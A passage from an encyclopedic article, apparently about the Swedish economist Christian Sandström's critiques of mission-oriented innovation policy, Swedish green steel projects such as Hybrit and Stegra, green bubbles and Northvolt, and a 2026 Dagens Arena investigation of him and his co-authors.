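The same weaknesses prevent the review from showing that missions fail. Batbaatar and colleagues accept this, writing that "we therefore remain uninformed about the success rate of innovation missions". They suggest that technological and agricultural missions succeed more often than social and ecological ones. This is plausible, since a technical result such as a rocket landing is easy to verify, but four failures are too few to establish a pattern. The four include an American high-speed rail project from the same years as the moon landing and an Australian-funded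 scheme to protect forests in Indonesia, which shrank into a small demonstration project.

Mazzucato has argued that cost-benefit analysis suits small changes within an existing market, not policies meant to create new ones. Batbaatar and colleagues partly agree, because they think existing methods can't capture the indirect effects of a large mission. So they criticise missions for lacking analyses that they doubt anyone could provide. They could reasonably answer that governments shouldn't spend on this scale if nobody can tell afterwards whether the spending was worth it, but this argument for caution would apply even if most missions worked.

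### Seven objections, and an eighth

The review appeared in a second edited volume, *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024). Sandström edited it with Magnus Henrekson, who studies the economics of entrepreneurship, and Mikael Stenkula, who studies taxes and entrepreneurship. Both are at the Research Institute of Industrial Economics in Stockholm, which Henrekson headed from 2005 to 2020. The book has 16 chapters of theory, evidence and alternatives, from which the editors drew seven objections to missions. In 2026 they restated these objections in the Swedish journal Ekonomisk Debatt, with new examples from a third volume, on green policy. *EU:s gröna giv* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2026) applies them to the European Green Deal, the EU's programme for climate neutrality by 2050. By then Sandström was a docent, a senior academic rank, at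 Chalmers and was affiliated with Linnaeus University.

They first argue that climate change is more complex than a moon landing, which is a defined engineering task, because it has many causes and no single solution. Their example is Germany, which closed its 17 nuclear reactors early as it moved to renewable energy, and ended up with expensive electricity and a dependence on imported gas. But the loss of Russian gas after 2022 also raised German prices, and closing down a technology is different from a mission to develop one.

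Two more objections are that politicians and officials have interests of their own, and that companies and lobby groups seek privileges from them. Sweden's promotion of ethanol cars in the 2000s is the example given for both. A serving minister had close ties to groups that profited from domestic ethanol, and the farmers' cooperative Lantmännen secured decisions that favoured Swedish agriculture, even at EU level.

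Decision-makers also lack information, as when governments expanded wind and solar power before the necessary storage and grids were in place. Missions distort competition if they favour some technologies, and Henrekson and colleagues argue that wind and solar producers have paid only a fraction of the costs they impose on the electricity system. They cite the battery maker Northvolt as an example of moral hazard, which arises when the state guarantees a loan, because the owners keep the gains while taxpayers carry much of the loss. Finally, missions ignore opportunity cost, since money spent on fossil-free hydrogen might have cut emissions more in another industry.

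All seven are real risks, and private companies face several of them too. According to Batbaatar and colleagues, the difference is that a firm with a bad idea loses money, whereas a state can keep going and even find measures by which it looks successful. But a list of risks doesn't show how often they ruin a project. The title of the 2024 journal article that sets out the objections, "Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice", makes a claim about frequency that the review of 49 missions can't support. The newer examples don't help much either, because they are mostly well-known failures. Studying only famous successes makes missions look too good, and a book about the pitfalls of green deals has the opposite bias.

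The eighth objection, new in 2026, is psychological. A single vote hardly ever decides anything, so a voter loses almost nothing by supporting a policy that feels virtuous but does not work. People also use political opinions to show who they are, and tend to believe claims they hear often. Henrekson and colleagues add that if people think a threat is large enough, even very risky projects seem reasonable. This may explain why bad policies are popular, but it is not evidence that any particular policy is bad, since the same habits of mind could also lead people to support or oppose good ones.

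The article is stronger on particular targets. The EU planned to produce up to ten million tonnes of renewable hydrogen a year by 2030. Henrekson and colleagues calculate that this would take about 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, while all of France's reactors together produce about 360.

Their alternative is a single emissions trading system for nearly the whole economy, with no subsidies for particular industries or technologies. Companies would have to buy permits for their emissions but could choose how to reduce them. Any additional support should be temporary, open to competition and possible to evaluate. They argue that gradual improvement works, citing a 28 percent fall in the EU's carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2021, while its economy grew by more than half. The EU also subsidised renewable energy for much of that time, so the figures don't show how much of the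 fall came from prices and ordinary technical progress.

A carbon price makes polluters pay, but it also leaves Arrow's problem unsolved, because a company that develops a cleaner process still can't stop others from learning from it. This is the usual economic argument for supporting new technology in addition to pricing carbon. Henrekson and colleagues are not entirely neutral themselves. They present the case for larger long-term investments in nuclear power by the EU and its member states, though they concede that lobbying, political interference and moral hazard affect nuclear projects too.

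## Green industry and public controversy, 2021 to 2026

Sandström's doubts about state-led innovation reached a much wider public when he applied them to steel. In spring 2021, he, Magnus Henrekson and the entrepreneurship researcher Siri Terjesen asked in the business newspaper Dagens Industri whether "green" steel was really green. They were referring to two projects in the far north of Sweden that planned to make steel with hydrogen instead of coal.

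Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen. A blast furnace uses carbon from coal to remove the oxygen, which produces carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, producing water vapour instead. The result is sponge iron, which an electric furnace can melt into steel. The process causes almost no emissions if the hydrogen comes from splitting water with fossil-free electricity, but splitting the water takes enormous amounts of power.

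The state-owned mining company LKAB, the steelmaker SSAB and the state-owned power company Vattenfall launched the Hybrit project in 2016. H2 Green Steel, a private company later renamed Stegra, planned a plant in the town of Boden. Hybrit says the steel industry produces 7 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions, and expects the new process to let SSAB cut Sweden's emissions by 10 percent.

### The first articles on steel

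Four researchers at Lund University replied on 2 April 2021. Henrekson, Sandström and Terjesen answered ten days later in *Nuvarande politik stjälper snarare än hjälper hållbar utveckling* ("Current policy hinders rather than helps sustainable development", 2021). They wanted the state to set rules for results and let companies choose the technology. They argued that tax money has other uses, that the state may back the wrong technology, and that companies take more risks when somebody else pays. Sandström later objected to missions for much the same reasons.

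H2 Green Steel would create about 1,500 jobs and use 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as the whole region of Skåne, which has 1.4 million inhabitants and nearly 600,000 jobs. Together, the steel projects would need half of Sweden's electricity production, which could raise prices for households and other industries. The comparison with Skåne is a little unfair, since paper mills and smelters also use a lot of power per job. The important question is whether the steel is worth more than whatever else the electricity could have produced.

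They also claimed that the same electricity could cut emissions ten times as much if it replaced other sources of power. Based on later figures, the difference appears to be much smaller. The Local, an English-language news site, reported in February 2023 that Hybrit's first large plant would prevent 14.3 million tonnes of emissions over ten years. The project expected the plant to use about 5 terawatt-hours a year, so it would save roughly 0.29 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A coal-fired power station emits around 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so replacing coal power would save about three times as much. That is still a serious objection, but Sweden burns hardly any coal for electricity, so the power would have to be exported to countries that do.

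The article ended with the hope that somebody would prove it wrong. Mats Bladh made a good attempt in the journal Ekonomisk Debatt, arguing that neutrality between technologies favours whatever already exists. Henrekson, Sandström and Alm conceded much of this in *Slutreplik om vätgasstålsatsningen i Norrland* (2022). They accepted that established technologies have benefited from years of learning, that their plants are already in place, and that their owners have more influence over policy, so there are good reasons in principle to support new ones.

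They answered that such support can also be neutral. Sweden banned lead in petrol without telling oil companies how to replace it, and a carbon tax does not prescribe how to cut emissions. EU money for hydrogen, by contrast, amounted to roughly Sweden's annual GDP. Two other Swedish companies, GreenIron and FerroSilva, were developing other ways to make fossil-free steel and would have to compete with three companies that the state owned or controlled.

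The point about the rivals is strong. The ban and the tax are less convincing examples, because neither shows what neutral support for a first, very expensive plant would look like. One answer might be an auction that paid for each tonne of avoided emissions, whatever the method.

### Green bubbles and other people's money

Sandström was meanwhile developing a general explanation with Rickard Björnemalm, a student and research assistant. They use "green bubble" to mean overinvestment in climate-related industry, driven by subsidies and political support. In Sandström and Björnemalm (2023), *Gröna bubblor skapas av politiska systemfel* ("Green bubbles are created by political system failures"), the process starts when politicians who want to look decisive make large sums available. Applicants promise what the politicians want, and interest groups shape the rules in their own favour. Few people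 question the spending while money is available, especially if it comes from the EU and other countries have paid most of it. The gap between what politicians promise and what the technology can do widens until the bubble bursts.

Their main example is Sekab, a small municipal company in Örnsköldsvik that tried to make ethanol from cellulose. The prime minister gave an inauguration speech in 2004, state agencies provided generous support, and the company expanded abroad with plans to supply all of Scandinavia. Sekab left local taxpayers with debts in the billions of kronor. A former development engineer recalled that the calculations were unrealistic, but that no one asked critical questions because of hopes for the climate, jobs and growth. In Gothenburg, the municipal energy company's Gobigas project, which made gas from twigs and branches, ended with debts of almost two billion kronor.

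To show how a subsidy changes a company's incentives, Sandström and Björnemalm suppose that a firm receives 500 million kronor to develop a technology. It can spend 400 million of its own money and still come out 100 million ahead. This is too simple, since a grant normally covers part of a project's costs and the firm can't keep it, but the same reasoning holds if a plant costs 900 million, the grant pays 500 million of that, and the plant is worth only 500 million. The company pays 400 million and gains 100 million, so it has an incentive to put effort into winning the grant and to build the plant, even though society as a whole loses 400 million.

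Not everyone accepts Sandström's diagnosis. Henrik Thunman, a professor at Chalmers, called Gobigas a technical success, and his colleague Hans Hellsmark wrote that it could equally be an example of industrial policy that was too weak. Thunman's claim is compatible with Sandström's, because a plant can work technically and still produce gas that is too expensive to sell. Hellsmark's is harder to reconcile with it. If costs would have fallen in a second and third plant, Gothenburg stopped too early, and the case studies of failed projects can't rule this out. A theory of bubbles is also more useful if it can identify a bubble before it bursts, and in 2023 steel was the obvious test.

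### The dispute over Hybrit

That February, the Swedish Energy Agency was considering Hybrit's application for 4.9 billion kronor towards a demonstration plant in Gällivare. Jimmie Åkesson, leader of the right-wing populist Sweden Democrats, questioned whether the agency should pay, and Henrekson compared the project to the Titanic. Sandström and Henrekson also wrote a series of articles in the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet with a new co-author, the nuclear physicist Jan Blomgren.

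Bengt Flyckt and Kurt Kalla, both from the mining supply industry, objected that LKAB and SSAB were successful companies. The state had already set money aside for such projects, they argued, so not applying for it would be a dereliction of duty. Blomgren, Henrekson and Sandström replied in *Blunda inte för riskerna med Hybrit* ("Don't ignore the risks of Hybrit", 2023) that the same reasoning had made the ethanol and biogas companies careless. LKAB planned to invest at least 400 billion kronor, which they thought the board of a privately owned company would have refused to do. They added that the full plan needed 70 terawatt-hours a year and that the companies should pay for the power lines.

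They also noted that SSAB's market value was only 2 to 2.5 times its adjusted operating profit for 2022, and took this as a sign that investors distrusted Hybrit. But 2022 was an exceptionally good year for steelmakers, and investors seldom pay much for profits they expect to fall.

Svante Axelsson, who coordinated the government initiative Fossil Free Sweden, told The Local that the critics were wrong about the finances. He said that Hybrit was "bankable from the beginning", that customers would pay 25 percent more for the steel, and that the full expansion would get no public money. The companies later cut their application to 3.7 billion kronor, and in late 2023 the agency granted 3.1 billion. By then Hybrit's owners had paid about three-quarters of the development costs, around 1.7 billion kronor. LKAB's chief executive, Jan Moström, welcomed the state's willingness to share the initial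 risk.

Both sides were partly right about the subsidies. The grant came to less than 1 percent of LKAB's planned investment, so calling the whole scheme grant-funded would be misleading. But the state owns LKAB, so taxpayers would have borne its losses with or without a grant. State ownership is therefore a bigger issue than the 4.9 billion that dominated the debate.

In April three of the Lund researchers, Max Åhman, Fredrik NG Andersson and Lars J Nilsson, argued for an active green industrial policy. In their view, the Paris Agreement and Sweden's climate laws left the country little choice. The state should support investments and infrastructure, but it should also be open to scrutiny and prepared for things to develop differently, and companies should carry much of the risk. In *Inbyggda problem i den gröna industripolitiken* ("Built-in problems in green industrial policy") (Blomgren,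 Henrekson and Sandström, 2023), the critics compared this to recommending apple pie without apples. They argued that a policy with 430 billion euros tied to hydrogen could not easily change direction, and that its application procedures encouraged secrecy. They had asked in some thirty articles where electricity equal to Finland's entire consumption would come from, and had received no proper answer.

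The question about electricity was fair, and the companies handled it badly. According to *Anders Sundström förstärker bara likheterna med Stålverk 80* (Henrekson and Sandström, 2024), Moström answered that "it has to work". But the Lund researchers' wider case is stronger than the apple pie joke suggests. The Roosevelt Institute's *Leading with Industrial Policy* describes how parties on the left and right agreed on net-zero emissions by 2045, which showed companies where to invest. Sandström worries that the state can't stop, but a Lund doctoral thesis that Åhman and Nilsson helped to supervise, Algers's *Steel decarbonisation in the early 21st century*, concludes that ambitious policy has been critical to the new steelmaking, and that it suffers when governments keep changing course.

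Past projects give some support to both sides of the controversy. Sandström and Henrekson often mention Stålverk 80, a state steelworks planned for Luleå in the 1970s but never completed. *Industrisatsningarna i norra Sverige*, a report from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), also treats Stålverk 80 as a failure, but it cites successful infrastructure projects too, as well as a nuclear programme that succeeded after a bad start.

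The best independent support for the critics came from Per-Olov Johansson and Bengt Kriström, professors of resource economics in Umeå. They estimated that the steel projects could cost society 200 to 250 billion kronor more than they were worth. Their research centre, CERE, calls the initiative commendable for the climate in its summary, *Is Sweden barrelling towards the next steel crisis*, but says that the figures only add up with extremely low electricity prices and customers willing to pay more.

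Sandström and Henrekson cited the estimate in *SVT:s osakliga dokumentär om grönt stål borde inte ha visats i riksdagen* (2023), an attack on a documentary by the public broadcaster SVT that had been shown in parliament. They complained that H2 Green Steel's chief executive, Henrik Henriksson, had mocked the critics in the studio discussion afterwards as professors from "folk high schools" (adult education colleges), and that nobody had challenged him. In *Harald Mix slipper alla kritiska frågor* (Henrekson and Sandström, 2023), they accused journalists of relying on information from the steel companies' lobbyists and communications agencies. Supporters of the projects also raised more substantial objections. The finance professor Per Strömberg said that a report by Henrekson's collaborator David Sundén had not been through scientific review and rested on subjective assumptions, as Henrekson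 and Sundén acknowledge in *Leverera med kvalitet, kostnadseffektivt och utan förseningar och fördyrningar* (2024).

### Wind power, Northvolt and the forecasts

The steel plans also depended on wind power, which most people in the debate considered the only fossil-free source that could expand in time. In 2025 Sandström and C. Steinbeck asked in Ekonomisk Debatt whether Swedish wind power was a green bubble, and pointed to problems with its economic viability. Wind farms in the same area tend to produce at the same time, which lowers the price just when they have most to sell. Electricity buyers gain from the low prices, so any losses to the owners don't by themselves show that the turbines were a waste for society, but they do make it harder to believe that investors would build enough turbines for the steelworks.

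The battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025. Sandström published the book *Northvoltkraschen* ("The Northvolt crash") that year and a chapter explaining the bankruptcy in 2026. Leif Östling, a former chief executive of the truck maker Scania, says on Sandström's website that Sandström "has been proven right time and again". This is difficult to check for Northvolt, because the book and the chapter explain a collapse that had already happened rather than predicting it. Sandström's 2021 warnings about large, subsidised green projects do fit the company, but they were about steel, and warnings this general would fit any such project that failed.

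His steel forecasts have clear dates and have held up fairly well. LKAB postponed its sponge iron plans indefinitely and turned to high-grade ore, rare earth metals and phosphorus, according to Henrekson's *HYBRIT* (2025). The technology worked on a small scale. In February 2025 Hybrit reported that its pilot hydrogen store had been a success, and a year later it received permission to run the store until 2031. The critics were therefore right to doubt the business case and the electricity supply. It is still unclear whether the state chose the wrong technology, as they feared.

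Henrekson lists growing criticism among the reasons LKAB changed its plans, so the critics may have helped bring about what they predicted. In 2021 they had also warned that public money makes such projects very hard to stop, but LKAB did stop, after the state had granted 3.1 billion kronor. The predicted rise in electricity prices was never properly tested, because LKAB's plants would have accounted for most of the demand.

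Stegra was in trouble by the autumn of 2025, when The Conservative, a partisan right-wing site, called its obstacles insurmountable and named Sandström and Henrekson as leading critics. It was too early to be sure the obstacles were insurmountable. In March 2026 Henrekson and colleagues wrote that the plant might still work technically, though they expected it to be a loss for society. They also wrote that most hydrogen projects had already been shelved or scrapped. The article they cite for this has a more cautious headline, that 80 percent of EU projects face cancellation this decade.

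### After Jönköping

Sandström described his recent work in an email interview with Dagens Arena, *Jag har tagit fram kunskap om gröna omställningen* (2026). He worked at JIBS from 2020 to the end of 2024, and has since written for the business magazine Affärsvärlden and run a research project at the Hamrin foundation. He also has a book series, *Gröna Bubblor* ("Green Bubbles"), and regularly gives talks on the same subject.

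Sandström no longer seems to be affiliated with Ratio. His bylines in Ekonomisk Debatt in 2022 and early 2023 mention the institute, but his March 2026 byline does not. The older website that still lists him at Ratio is out of date, since it also lists him at JIBS.

### The Dagens Arena investigation

In late August 2026, about two weeks before the Swedish general election, the online newspaper Dagens Arena published Janne Sundling's long investigation of the critics, *Det antigröna expertlaget* ("The anti-green team of experts"). It described a five-year lobbying campaign against wind power and green industry. Sundling (2026) wrote that the group had appeared 280 times in right-wing alternative media since 2021, including 126 times on Riks, a channel with links to the Sweden Democrats. He also claimed that wealthy investors supported the group with millions of kronor, and that the public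 mostly could not find out who they were.

The count covers appearances on alternative media's television channels in which members of the group discussed energy or the green transition. The people counted were mainly Sandström, Henrekson, Blomgren, Steinbeck, Sundén and Mikael Stenkula, Sandström's co-editor on the books about missions. The total is good evidence that these channels gave the critics a regular platform, but it doesn't show how much each of them contributed, whether they coordinated their appearances, whether anybody paid them or how often they appeared elsewhere.

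Sandström objected to most of this. He did not understand why Sundling had counted his appearances together with other people's, and would answer only for his own. He noted that SVT, Swedish Radio, TV4 and the four biggest national newspapers had all covered his work, and that Sundling had not discussed the research at all.

Sundling asked whether the critics were doing what they accused the steel and wind companies of doing. Sandström answered that a special interest pays a lobbyist to influence particular political decisions. He said that no company or trade association had funded him and that he had not tried to bring about a specific outcome. He had done much of the work on steel and wind as a university employee, and Swedish universities are supposed to share their knowledge with the public.

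Sundling offers no evidence that a special interest paid Sandström, and "lobbyist" is a poor word for someone without a client. The inventors' association, an interest group, did pay for one of his studies in 2014, but that study had nothing to do with green industry. His claim that he did not seek a specific outcome is less convincing. He co-wrote articles against Hybrit while the Energy Agency was deciding on its grant, and they are hard to read as neutral about the result. He was probably campaigning for his conclusions, as academics are entitled to do.

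He also said that published research supported everything he had written in the media, including his first articles on steel. This is true of the later articles, which draw on book chapters and journal papers. But the April 2021 reply relied mostly on what had gone wrong with ethanol and biogas, and none of the three sources it lists is a study of steel.

Sundling asked Sandström whether it was a problem to investigate the green transition for Affärsvärlden, a magazine whose backers were largely anonymous. Sandström replied that he knew who they were, that they had no influence over the journalism and that they had no stake in the green transition. Readers have to take his word for this. He and Henrekson had demanded openness from the steel companies, and it is reasonable to demand the same openness about the magazine's backers.

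Dagens Arena put the question to Anna Tyllström, who studies lobbying at Uppsala University, in a follow-up article, *När experten blir lobbyist* (2026). She thought it was probably a mixture, with campaigns driving some of the activity and interest groups also picking up the work of academics who had long and sincerely held these views. Her answer is milder than Sundling's accusation and allows that Sandström's account of himself may be true. In his articles, Sandström also accepts that emissions must fall and argues about how to reduce them, unlike members of the group who, according to Sundling, call the climate threat "unverified".

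Dagens Arena has its own position in the dispute. It belongs to Arenagruppen, a left-leaning organisation that also runs the PR and communication agency Arena Opinion. In an editorial, *Granskningen av antigröna expertlaget viktig bild* (2026), Håkan A Bengtsson praised the investigation and called green industry the best way to secure the Swedish welfare model. He noted that many in the trade unions and the labour movement had high hopes for it, and dismissed the idea that the projects depended on massive state subsidies. He conceded that there was much to criticise about Northvolt.
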